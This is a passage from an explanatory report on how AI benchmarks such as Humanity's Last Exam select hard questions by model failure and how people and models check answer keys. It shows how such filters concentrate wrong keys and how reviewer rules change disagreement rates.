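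There is less evidence that a model's questions favour related models. On the generated CondaQA questions, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3-mini gained the most, but GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote them, gained only 3.0 points. On DROP, Llama gained more than any OpenAI model. GPT models wrote and screened the *ChemExplain* questions, yet GPT-5.4's leads of 0.4 points over Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.6 over Gemini 3.1 Pro were not significant. In both cases people supplied the answers, which fits the finding that wrong answer keys cause most of the bias.

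### Questions that the author cannot solve

A model that works out its own answer keys can be trusted only on questions it solves reliably, so it can write a test for weaker models but hardly one that measures the limits of the strongest. Asking another model to check the key helps only if checking is easier than solving. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gives some reason to think it is. Small open models came within about 10% of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging proofs of olympiad problems, although their verdicts were up to 25% less consistent from one attempt to the next. But *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that even frontier models missed critical errors in more advanced mathematics.

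The answer key can come from a source, as in *ChemExplain*, or from a calculation, rather than from the model that wrote the question. For *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), models wrote question templates with gaps for the details. A program filled the gaps, analysed the data and computed the answer, even when this took several steps. It also produced the distractors by changing the analysis, such as by swapping two variables or altering an operator. Computing the key avoids arithmetic slips, but the program has to do what the question asks. If a template asks for a mean and the program computes a median, almost every question made from it will have a wrong key.

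A benchmark that asks for formal proofs does not need stored answers. *MathlibLemma* (2026) contains 4,028 generated statements in the proof-checking language Lean. A model passes an item only if Lean accepts its proof, so neither the author nor the examiner needs to know a proof beforehand. Lean had already checked that the statements were well formed, but a well-formed statement can be false. No model could prove a false statement, so it would look like a very hard question.

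*ALPS* (2026) reduces this risk for part of its material. A program generates mathematical laws, and a checker tests the solutions that models submit. For 63 of the laws, the researchers had certified that a simple solution exists. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, produced valid solutions for only six of them, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced none. A question can therefore be well posed, hard for a model and automatically gradable even if no expert wrote it, at least in areas of mathematics where software can check the solution.

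Models can also pose questions whose answers nobody knows. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026), a model-based system wrote 665 research problems in differential geometry. Human reviewers found that many were new to experts and worth studying, though not very exciting. To use such a problem in a benchmark, somebody would first have to solve it or put it into a form that software can check.

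## Using model failure to select hard questions

Difficulty ratings from experts and models are unreliable, so benchmark makers usually keep only the questions that the models they test answer incorrectly. This filter can also keep questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked wrong.

### HLE's filter

Reviewers saw a question submitted to HLE only after language models had failed to answer it. Text questions went to six models: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions with pictures went to only four, because o1-mini and o1-preview could not process images. GPT-4o then checked whether each answer matched the author's key. An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model may have guessed.

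That allowance saved many questions. Suppose six models know nothing about a question and each picks one of five options at random. The chance that no more than one of them is right is

0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66.

If all six models had to fail, the chance would be only 0.26. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* also describes the rule as requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. With six models and five options, the two versions agree, since one right answer in six is 17% and guessing yields 20%. With four models, one right answer is 25%, so a picture question could pass the first version but fail the second.

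The table shows how many questions were left after each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logged attempts | over 70,000 | |
| Submissions that defeated the models | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | 6,000 | 46% |
| Public questions | 2,500 | 42% |

The model check therefore eliminated about 57,000 attempts, far more than the reviewers did. These may include several versions of the same question, because authors could change a question and try again. The rules encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changing the number of options. The last row also overstates the number of rejections, since some of the 6,000 candidates went into a private set that the organisers keep to detect models trained on the public questions.

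Phan and colleagues told reviewers to confirm that the models had actually answered wrongly, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected a right answer. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* reports that GPT-4o's answers to 3,968 Japanese quiz questions matched the official ones literally in 83.6% of cases, and in 95.0% when the researchers accepted variant spellings. About 70% of the apparent failures in that study were therefore right answers written differently. The problem is worse in Japanese, which has several scripts, than it would be for a numerical answer in English, and HLE's use of a model as judge should have made it less common there.

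HLE's reviewers also watched for questions that were hard only because of the test conditions. The screening models had no calculator and could not run code, so they could fail on a long but routine calculation. In the second review round, such questions belonged in the same low category as very basic questions that models got wrong.

### Removing questions that a search can answer

After HLE's release, the organisers also checked for questions whose answers were easy to find online. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with web search, along with Perplexity's Sonar models. If a model answered a question correctly with search but not without it, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Questions whose answers appeared in a research paper or book could stay, as long as a simple search did not turn up the answer. Leading models scored about the same on HLE before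 and after the removals, so easily searchable questions had not distorted the scores much.

This check also relies on the answer key. If a model finds the right answer by searching but the key is wrong, the answer counts as another failure, and the question stays in the exam without anyone looking at it.

### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

A short calculation shows how serious this can be. Let w be the share of drafts with a wrong key. Let s be the share of sound drafts that defeat the models, and t the share of wrongly keyed drafts that do. Of all the drafts, wt are wrongly keyed and pass the filter, and (1 − w)s are sound and pass. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is therefore

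wt / (wt + (1 − w)s).

Suppose authors submit 2,000 drafts and 5% of them, or 100, have wrong answer keys. If the models fail 95% of these, 95 pass the filter. If the models also fail 15% of the 1,900 drafts with correct keys, another 285 pass. The filtered set then has 380 questions, and 25% of them have wrong keys.

Now suppose the benchmark maker switches to better models, which answer only 5% of the sound drafts incorrectly. The question writers are as careful as before, and the same 95 drafts with wrong answer keys pass the filter, but only 95 sound drafts do, so half of the filtered set now has wrong answer keys.

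The filter multiplies the odds that a key is wrong by t/s. In both cases the odds start at 1 to 19. The multiplier is about 6.3 in the first case, which gives odds of 1 to 3, and 19 in the second, which gives even odds. Since t can't rise above 100%, almost all the growth in the multiplier comes from s getting smaller as models improve. The table shows the share of wrong keys after filtering, with t at 95% throughout.

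| Sound drafts that defeat the models | 1% of drafts wrongly keyed | 5% of drafts wrongly keyed | 10% of drafts wrongly keyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 25% | 41% |
| 5% | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| 1% | 49% | 83% | 91% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for HLE. In the first example, 19% of the drafts pass, which happens to match the share of HLE's attempts that passed. But 19% would also pass if only 1% of the drafts had wrong keys and the models failed on 18.2% of the sound ones, and then only 5% of the passing drafts would have wrong keys. A benchmark maker can't tell from the pass rate alone which of these situations applies.

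The calculation also treats every key as either right or wrong, although many disputed questions are ambiguous. It leaves out human review, which should remove some of the errors. And it takes t as given, although t depends on where the mistakes come from. Models often gave the same wrong answers that *SuperGPQA*'s annotators found on exercise websites. A filter would discard a question with such a key as too easy, so t would be low. A question writer's own mistake in a new calculation is much less likely to match a model's answer.

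Question writers can make flawed questions more or less common, depending on how they respond to the models' answers. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a careful writer may recheck the solution and find the mistake. But a writer who keeps changing a question until every model fails, as HLE's rewards encouraged, may make the question faulty in the process.

### Hard for some models and not for others

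Researchers in natural language processing were debating this kind of selection before HLE. They used the term "adversarial data collection" for a method in which people write questions while a model answers them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. The original DROP is an example.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected that selecting questions a model fails makes a test hard for that model without making it a better test of the underlying ability. If the model is good at negation, for instance, the method removes questions about negation, even though they may be a necessary part of the task and other models may still fail them. Defenders of the method, such as the makers of Dynabench, a platform for collecting questions in this way, proposed repeating the process in rounds with newer models.

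Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering existing test sets with 18 models. Stronger filter models produced harder tests, but the choice of filter model could change the ranking of the tested models. The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, as the calculation above would predict if disagreement is often a sign of a faulty answer.

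Removing questions that a model can answer can distort rankings, as an extreme case shows. Suppose two models can each answer half of a large set of questions, and whether one can answer a question is unrelated to whether the other can. If a benchmark maker removes every question the first model can answer, the first model scores zero on the rest and the second scores 50%, although they are equally good. If both could answer the same half, both would score zero and the comparison would be fair. Filtering with several companies' models, as HLE did, spreads the disadvantage among them, although four of HLE's six models came from OpenAI.

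HLE's early results may contain some of this bias. The table gives the scores that Phan and colleagues reported for the text-only questions.

| Model | Part of the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
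| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% |

The two highest-scoring models were not used to filter the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini may have outscored o1 simply because it was better at mathematics, where it scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%. But o1 was also at a disadvantage because it had already failed the exact-match questions during filtering. The scores cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

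The screening models did not score zero, for two reasons. First, the rule for multiple-choice questions let in some that one model had answered correctly. If exactly one of the six models had answered each multiple-choice question correctly, they would have averaged about 17% on those questions. Because 24% of the benchmark is multiple-choice, this would have added about four points to their average overall score. Second, models' answers vary between attempts. If each of six models has a 30% chance of solving a question, there is a 12% chance that all of them fail on a single try. The HLE organisers kept questions that models failed during screening but later solved, and warned that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

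Newer models soon did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%, although their makers could have seen the public questions by then. Phan and colleagues had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3.

As scores rise, questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of those that the best models still fail. HLE's auditors disputed the answers to an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. If all of these were among the 44.5% that Claude Fable 5 failed, they would make up about a third of its failures. A benchmark maker who used that model to select HLE's hardest questions would get a set with a much higher share of disputed answers than the original.

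### Questions that people find easy

Model failure is also poor evidence that a question requires expertise. HLE's instructions let reviewers accept a question below graduate level if the models failed it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such failures. Google DeepMind released their benchmark of 544 elementary prompts in November 2026. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

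Kelly and colleagues started from new models' mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new prompts to test the same basic skills. Each prompt had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to seem absurd. The prompts also had to pass a difficulty filter, which was much less strict than HLE's. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tried each prompt four times, and the prompt passed if any of them gave even one wrong answer.

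The two filters select very different questions. Suppose every model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries is 64%, so the question would probably qualify for Humanity's First Exam. The chance that six models all fail on one try each is about 1 in 64 million, so it would almost certainly not get into HLE as an exact-match question.

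Kelly and colleagues built a family of four similar prompts from each prompt they kept for the final set. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when given four tries. When they had to answer every prompt in a family correctly every time, their average fell to 85.8%. If that means four tries at each of four prompts, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would succeed on only 61% of the families. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain families.

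Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that models get wrong, with $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise as prizes. People don't need a degree to find such questions or check their answers.

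The Japanese quiz study shows how a filter can change what a benchmark tests. One question asked for a portable light, often used for camping, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek for "torch". In the quiz app that supplied the data, 67% of players correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch". Across the question set, GPT-4o scored 96.6% when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87.3% when it had no entry, while the players' scores were similar, at 41.9% and 40.5%.

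Questions whose answers had no entry made up 11% of the set. By these figures, they would make up 28% if only the questions that GPT-4o failed were kept. Filtering by the players' mistakes would leave their share at 11%. A model filter therefore raises the share of questions with obscure answers, which people find hardly any harder than the rest. HLE could include such questions, since its rules accepted trivia and local customs as well as graduate-level problems.

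Questions with numerical answers had a similar but smaller effect. GPT-4o got 92.2% of them right, compared with 95.0% overall. Many required counting. Answering how many US states have a coastline, for example, requires knowing whether each of the 50 states has one.

The players' overall scores are a weak basis for comparing people with models, because players could buzz in before seeing the whole question and nobody knows how skilled they were. Given only the first quarter of each question, GPT-4o scored 44.2%, slightly above the players' average of 41.6%. Differences in scores between groups of questions are more informative, because all the human scores came from the same game.

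### Checking keys first, or keeping questions that models solve

In the example with 2,000 drafts, checking the answer keys before running the filter leaves the same final share of wrong keys as checking them afterwards. A reviewer who finds 80 of the 95 wrong keys that would pass the filter leaves 15 in the benchmark either way. But checking first means examining all 2,000 drafts instead of 380. Most of the extra work would go into questions where a model's answer matches the key, which is some evidence that the key is right.

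The order does matter if reviewers correct wrong keys instead of discarding the questions. A question may have passed the filter only because its key was wrong. If reviewers corrected all 95 keys after the filter, and these questions were as hard as the other drafts, about 81 would turn out to be too easy. The benchmark maker would have to run the models again on the corrected questions. Checking the keys first would avoid this second run, but examining 1,620 more drafts is much more work.

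To bring the share of wrong answer keys down to 5%, reviewers would have to catch 84% of the errors if the models fail on 15% of the sound drafts, and 95% if they fail on only 5%. HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, so they could not have caught that many.

Another remedy is to keep some of the questions that models solve. In the first example, the models' answers agree with the key on 1,620 drafts, and only five of those keys are wrong. Adding 380 of these questions to the 380 that passed the filter would lower the share of wrong keys from 25% to about 13%. The test would also still cover some of the skills that Bowman and Dahl feared a filter would remove, and it would be fairer to the models used to build it. CHASE's filter for mathematics problems kept some that GPT-4o-mini could solve.

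But adding these questions lowers the share of wrong keys without removing any of the 95. The models would also start with a score of about 50%, which leaves less room to measure improvement. HLE's organisers applied a mild version of this remedy when they kept questions that models later solved. If they had run the filter repeatedly and removed every question that any model happened to solve, they would have lost mostly sound questions and raised the share of wrong keys further.

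A less strict filter can deal with the errors more directly by keeping questions that models get right only some of the time. The occasional right answer supports the key, and the failures show that the question is still difficult. The perfect four-try scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest that its keys are mostly sound, though models that share a mistake could still confirm a wrong key. This method does not work for the questions HLE's organisers most wanted, those that no available model can answer, so people have to check those keys.

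## How people check the answers

When no model can answer a question, a person has to check whether its answer key is right. They can read the author's rationale, solve the question without seeing it, or search the literature for the answer. Each method catches mistakes that the others miss.

### Reading, solving and searching

Suppose the author of the question about the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 130 had forgotten the extra five in 125. In the rationale, the author would correctly state that there are 26 multiples of 5 and that five of them are also multiples of 25, but would wrongly conclude that the product ends in 26 + 5 = 31 zeros. A reviewer who checks off the steps may well approve it, while someone who counts the fives from scratch has a good chance of getting 32. By reading a rationale, reviewers can catch false statements, arithmetic slips, and keys that contradict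 the rationale, but they are much worse at catching what the author left out.

A person who solves a question afresh can't be misled by the author's argument, but makes mistakes of their own. Chen and colleagues report that eight chemists, who answered 600 *ChemExplain* questions without seeing the source papers, individually scored between 68.3% and 80.0% against the key. A majority backed the key on 94% of the questions, so most of the disagreements were probably the chemists' own errors. If a fresh solution differs from the key, somebody still has to compare the two arguments.

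Searching works best for recorded facts. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a re-examination of MMLU in which the checkers needed outside sources for almost all the questions in a category called Global Facts. They most often used the websites Our World in Data (18 cases) and Pew Research (15 cases). Sources sometimes conflicted. For a question about how corrupt people in Ethiopia considered political parties to be in 2013, Our World in Data supported MMLU's answer, but the Global Corruption Barometer, an international survey, contradicted it. In philosophy, the checkers could not find explicit support for several questions in any source. In abstract algebra, several of MMLU's answers were wrong, which a mathematician can establish by working out the problems.

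### HLE's reviewers and auditors

HLE's expert reviewers mainly judged whether each question followed the guidelines. Phan and colleagues recruited them through Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contract work on AI, and trained them. All had graduate degrees in their fields, but *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains that the organisers did not expect them to verify every rationale in full, because many questions were so specialised. In the second round, organisers and reviewers chose among the questions that had done well in the first. A clearly written question with a wrong answer key could therefore pass both rounds.

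The organisers looked for such errors in two main audits before the release, each with a sample of 200 questions. They hired students from top US universities to solve the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the student, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers searched the whole set for similar faults, then drew a new sample for the second. The final disagreement rate for the public questions was 15.4%, equivalent to about 385 of the 2,500.

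That estimate is rough, because a random sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The true number could be from about 260 to 510. The organisers call the figure an "expert disagreement rate", but the auditors were students, and the questions were supposed to be hard for people with graduate degrees. A student who cannot solve a question is unlikely to notice that its key is wrong. The question writers also helped settle the disputes. They knew the questions best, but they had a reason to defend them. Both problems probably made the rate too low. But a disputed question may be ambiguous and still have a defensible key, so 15.4% isn't an estimate of wrong keys alone.

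The organisers consider the rate of disagreement to be in line with other well-known benchmarks. The four they cite date from 2015 to 2019 and concern photographs, search queries, conversations about a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. People can reasonably disagree about what a photograph shows, but HLE's questions were supposed to have one objectively correct answer, so the same rate is a more serious fault there. In a later, less favourable check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) certified only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

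An overall rate doesn't show which questions are faulty. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, audited 40 of its 380 multiple-choice questions. Of the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly, the auditors recommended revising 14 and removing two. Of 20 that every model had answered correctly, they recommended revising five and removing none. One would expect this difference if wrong answer keys and unclear wording make questions look hard. The paper then recalculated the scores without the 21 criticised questions. But 340 of the remaining 359 had not been audited, and the hardest of those probably have many of the same faults.

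### Paying the public to find errors

After HLE's release, the organisers offered rewards to anyone who found a serious error. Scale AI excluded typos and other minor problems, and rewarded only the first person to report each error. The organisers alone decided whether a report was valid, and they did not guarantee payment. People had to report errors through a private form, and anyone who posted them publicly was disqualified. The organisers checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author when appropriate.

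A bug bounty can reach specialists a panel would lack. A virologist can skip thousands of questions and check the three she knows something about. But nobody has to look at any particular question, so a question with no reports may be sound, or it may not have been read by anyone competent to judge it. The ban on public discussion protected the exam from leaks but also kept readers from building on one another's doubts.

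The bounty ended on 21 March 2025. HLE had 3,000 questions when it was first released and 2,500 when Phan and colleagues finalised it on 3 April. The difference does not show how many errors the public found, because the organisers also removed searchable questions and replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve.

They have since continued the corrections in a separate version, HLE-Rolling, with help from outside experts. In the edition of 17 September 2026, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had kept private. The answer keys for these replacements need particular care, because wrong keys are more common among questions that models fail.

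### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and found some of them puzzling. In 2025, it used the agent and human experts to compare the answers and rationales of the text-only questions with published research. It found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The Decoder reported the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*.

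One disputed question is how long a drug remains usable after someone opens its ampoule in a sterile environment. An ampoule is a sealed glass container that holds a single dose. The answer key gives one hour, and the rationale cites the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse read the relevant chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials but not to ampoules, whose contents must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed.

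A reviewer with five minutes would probably have accepted the rationale, which names an official standard and explains why "one hour" is different from "immediately". Solving the question again would not have helped, because nobody can derive a pharmacy rule by reasoning. To find the error, the reviewer had to open the standard and notice which container the rule was about.

FutureHouse also published a set of 149 questions that its agent and experts had validated. HLE's subject percentages imply about 450 questions in biology, medicine and chemistry, some with pictures. FutureHouse therefore probably declined to certify many text questions even though it had not found their answers to be contradicted. An audit that reports only the share of wrong answers can give readers the impression that the rest are right.

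### The organisers' reply

The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that several reviewers examined the questions and that question writers could answer objections. The disagreement rate was about 18%. It rose to 25% when the organisers counted every question to which even one expert objected, and they noted that this was close to FutureHouse's figure.

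The organisers present this as an argument for having several reviewers. But it also means that 72% of questions with an objection were still in dispute at the end, so a single expert's objection usually held up.

They also argue that a literature search is not a fair test of answers from the authors' own experiments, or of questions that ask for the most plausible option. The first argument doesn't apply to the ampoule question, which depends on a published rule.

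The second fits another of FutureHouse's examples better. The question asks which of several foods adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The answer key gives nectar. According to the rationale, several papers report this, and three of the other foods are found only in New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. FutureHouse could not find any such report, but it did find a study of the stomachs of snakeflies and related insects, which contained aphids and occasionally pollen. Because the question asks what people have recorded, its author should have been able to name the record, even if a test-taker could still choose nectar as the most plausible option.

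The organisers also point out that expert physicians often disagree about complex health topics. That is a reason to be careful with such topics in an exam where every question is supposed to have one right answer, but it does little to excuse the questions already in it.

Neither side was neutral. FutureHouse makes tools for searching the literature and used the literature as its standard of truth, while the organisers were judging their own exam with help from the people who wrote the questions. The two sides also measured different things. Published papers can be wrong, so an answer that contradicts them may be right. FutureHouse's 29% therefore probably overstates the share of answer keys that are false, and the organisers' 18% may be closer. But if published research contradicts a key and the question's author supplies no evidence for it, the question fails HLE's own requirement of one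 objectively correct answer, even if the key later turns out to be right. By this stricter standard, a quarter or more of the questions in these subjects are unsuitable.

### How many objections should remove a question?

The difference between 18% and 25% comes largely from the rule for counting objections. Suppose three reviewers judge every question independently. Each wrongly rejects a sound question 10% of the time and catches a bad one 60% of the time. If a single objection is enough to remove a question, the reviewers lose

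1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

of the sound questions and catch

1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

of the bad ones. If at least two of them have to object, they lose only

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the sound questions, but they also catch only

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%

of the bad ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions, of which 150 are bad.

| Rule for removing a question | Questions removed | Sound questions lost | Bad questions left | Share of bad questions afterwards |
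|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects | 175 | 85 | 60 | 7.3% |
| Any of three reviewers objects | 371 | 230 | 10 | 1.5% |
| At least two of three object | 121 | 24 | 53 | 6.0% |
| All three object | 33 | 1 | 118 | 12.2% |

Although 15% of these questions are bad, the same panel could report a disagreement rate of 3%, 12% or 37%, depending on the rule. Under the strictest rule, the rate would still be 27% if none of the questions were bad. A disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many people checked each question and how many had to object.

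The strictest rule, which removes every question that any checker gets "wrong", becomes less practical as the panel grows. The eight chemists missed the labelled answer 26.7% of the time on average, which makes about 1,280 disagreements over 600 questions. At most eight of these could fall on each of the 36 questions where the labelled answer had no majority, and at most three on each of the others, so the disagreements must have involved at least 367 questions. The rule would therefore have removed at least 61% of the set, even though most of the chemists agreed with the labelled answer on all but 36 questions.

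A better rule is to examine a question more closely when a reviewer objects to it. Suppose, in the example, another expert examines the 371 questions with at least one objection and judges 90% of them correctly. The benchmark then loses 23 sound questions, about as many as under the majority rule, but keeps only 24 bad ones instead of 53. The extra expert has an easier task than the original reviewers because each objection points to a particular step or source. HLE's audits worked similarly, except that the author helped settle the dispute.

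### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. But reviewers in the same field often learned from the same textbooks and use the same conventions, so they may overlook the same error. If they read the author's rationale before forming their own opinion, they can all accept the same plausible but wrong step.

Suppose that a third of the bad questions contain a mistake that everyone in the field makes, and that each reviewer catches 90% of the other bad questions. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all the bad questions, as before. But a rule that removes a question after any objection now catches only 67% of them, instead of 94%. Adding more reviewers from the same field would hardly help, because they would miss the same third. The majority rule still catches 65%, so the strict rule has almost no advantage left, and it still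 rejects 27% of the sound questions.

Searching the web can cause the same problem among people with different training. FutureHouse suspected that the ampoule answer came from a misleading slide on the California pharmacy board's website, and found that AI research tools made the same mistake. An author, a reviewer and a chatbot may all find that slide and agree on its answer of one hour, much as *SuperGPQA*'s annotators and models agreed on wrong answers from exercise websites.

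Reviewers can also share a wrong objection. When the right answer is surprising, most people in the field may reject it, and a majority vote would then remove a question that tests unusual knowledge. In cases where one of HLE's reviewers found the decisive paper, it was better evidence than the others' votes. Reviewers should therefore have to give reasons, and they should see one another's reasons only after writing down their own answers.

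A benchmark maker can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by varying how reviewers check answers as well as who the reviewers are. One reviewer could solve the question without seeing the rationale, a second could check the rationale line by line, and a third could look up its sources. If a physicist and a chemist reach the same answer to a heat-capacity problem by different methods, their agreement is better evidence that the answer is correct than agreement between two chemists who followed the same solution.

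### What people outside the field can check

Some of these checks don't require a specialist. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the arithmetic in a rationale, check that the units are consistent, and confirm that the result matches the key. Such checks would have exposed most of the distractors in *SuperGPQA*'s radio question, but they can't show whether an author chose the right formula.

A careful reader can also find gaps in an argument without knowing the subject. The snakefly rationale explains why the foods from New Zealand must be wrong but gives no reason for rejecting another option, fungus. It also mentions "several papers" without naming them. Someone who has never heard of snakeflies can notice both omissions and send the question back to its author. A person with no training in pharmacy could open the cited chapter and see whether the one-hour rule mentions ampoules. If it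 doesn't, a pharmacist has to decide what follows.

Outsiders may be better than specialists at checking the wording, because they don't share the author's unstated conventions, such as which value to use for gravity. They will also ask about terms that everyone in the field understands, so an expert has to decide which of their questions need an answer. Still, an unnecessary definition does little harm compared with a missing one, which can make a correct answer count as wrong.

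Non-specialists can also check whether an answer is easy to find online. In HLE's check for searchable questions, a person only had to see whether an ordinary search led to the answer. This works well for names and dates, but it is less reliable when a website gives the same quantity in other units or calls the same chemical by a different name, since someone outside the field may not recognise the answer.

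## Language models as error finders

An expert may need half an hour or more to solve a hard question from scratch, so a benchmark with thousands of questions needs a way to choose which ones experts should examine. Models can answer all of them cheaply, and the pattern of their answers gives some idea of which questions contain mistakes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the simplest version of this method. The researchers gave models 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. When at most one model agreed with the answer key, they checked the question against the original exam materials. They found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam. One had three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions that nearly every model failed were hard, needed a picture, or referred to another question.

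### When stronger models do worse

Knowing which models failed also helps. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every question. Language models that do well on the rest of a test should therefore be more likely to answer each question correctly. If the weak models match the answer key and the strong ones don't, the key may be wrong.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models for each. For each benchmark, reviewers examined the 50 questions that fitted the expected pattern worst. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 had a real fault.

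Some of these faults were in the grading software or the answer options, not the answer key. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grading software accepted "$7" as the price of some ice cream but rejected "$7.00". One question in a Thai exam asked how many nouns a passage contained. The answer was seven, but text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven in the options as the similar numeral for three.

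Land and Bikel used a more flexible version of the Rasch formula on 114 models and seven benchmarks:

P(match with the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β))).

As before, θ is the model's ability and β the item's difficulty. The number a controls how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, c is the chance that a very weak model's answer matches the key, and d is the same chance for a very strong model. For each item, they fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, and the item is suspect.

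The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. About 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. By these figures, it found about 700 faulty items and missed about 550.

However, GPT-5.4 decided which items were faulty, so the test partly measures whether models agree with one another. Land and Bikel assumed that every answer key in GPQA Diamond was right, because the questions were too difficult to judge without expertise. GPQA Diamond is the only one of the seven benchmarks with graduate-level science questions written by experts, so the 81% is weak evidence about hard exam questions.

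Both methods also need some models to match the answer key on a question and others to miss it. A strict difficulty filter leaves mostly questions that every available model fails, so neither method works on them. If several models give the same answer to one of these questions, that may still be a clue that the key is wrong.

### SuperGPQA's quality inspection

*SuperGPQA* used such clues in its final inspection, after the students had rewritten the questions. Software first applied fixed rules, such as requiring the answer to be among the options. It also rejected text that a small language model predicted very poorly, which can be a sign that the text is garbled.

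Language models then checked whether each item was a complete multiple-choice question, belonged to its stated subject, and could be answered without a picture. They also looked for risky wording such as "which is not" and "most likely". To find missing information, a model tried to solve each question and reported its answer, its confidence, and whether it needed more information.

Missing information can be hard to notice. One rejected question asks for the resistance of a hollow carbon cylinder "as shown below". The picture is missing, and it presumably showed the direction of the current. The question still looks solvable because the text gives the cylinder's length, its inner and outer radius, and the resistivity of the carbon. If the current flows along the cylinder, the resistance is about 0.2 ohms, which is not among the options. If it flows from the inside to the outside, the resistance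 is 2.5 milliohms, which fits the answer key's 2.5, although the options have no units.

The team used seven models to pick out suspicious questions: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Experts then solved and revised these questions with unrestricted web access. In interviews, they reported spending over 30 minutes on each question, far longer than HLE's first-round reviewers spent. Finally, the team removed some of the questions that were easy for models.

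This was a sensible use of expert time, since half an hour on each of the 26,529 final items would have taken more than 13,000 hours. But a question that the models didn't flag could skip the most careful check. The dance question with the wrong date for *Sylvia* evidently passed the inspection, since it appears among the benchmark's published samples. The models were also not entirely independent of the questions, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written some of the distractors.

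### Several models, one wrong option

*SuperGPQA* found that a question was highly suspicious if several models chose the same option and it differed from the key. A ten-option question has nine distractors. Four models guessing independently among them would all choose the same one only once in 729 cases, so such agreement usually has a common cause.

Models may agree on an answer that differs from the key because the key is wrong and they have solved the problem correctly. They may also agree because the key is right and they have memorised the same faulty solution, such as those that *SuperGPQA* traced to exercise websites. An expert should change the key in the first case and not in the second, but the models' choices look the same in both.

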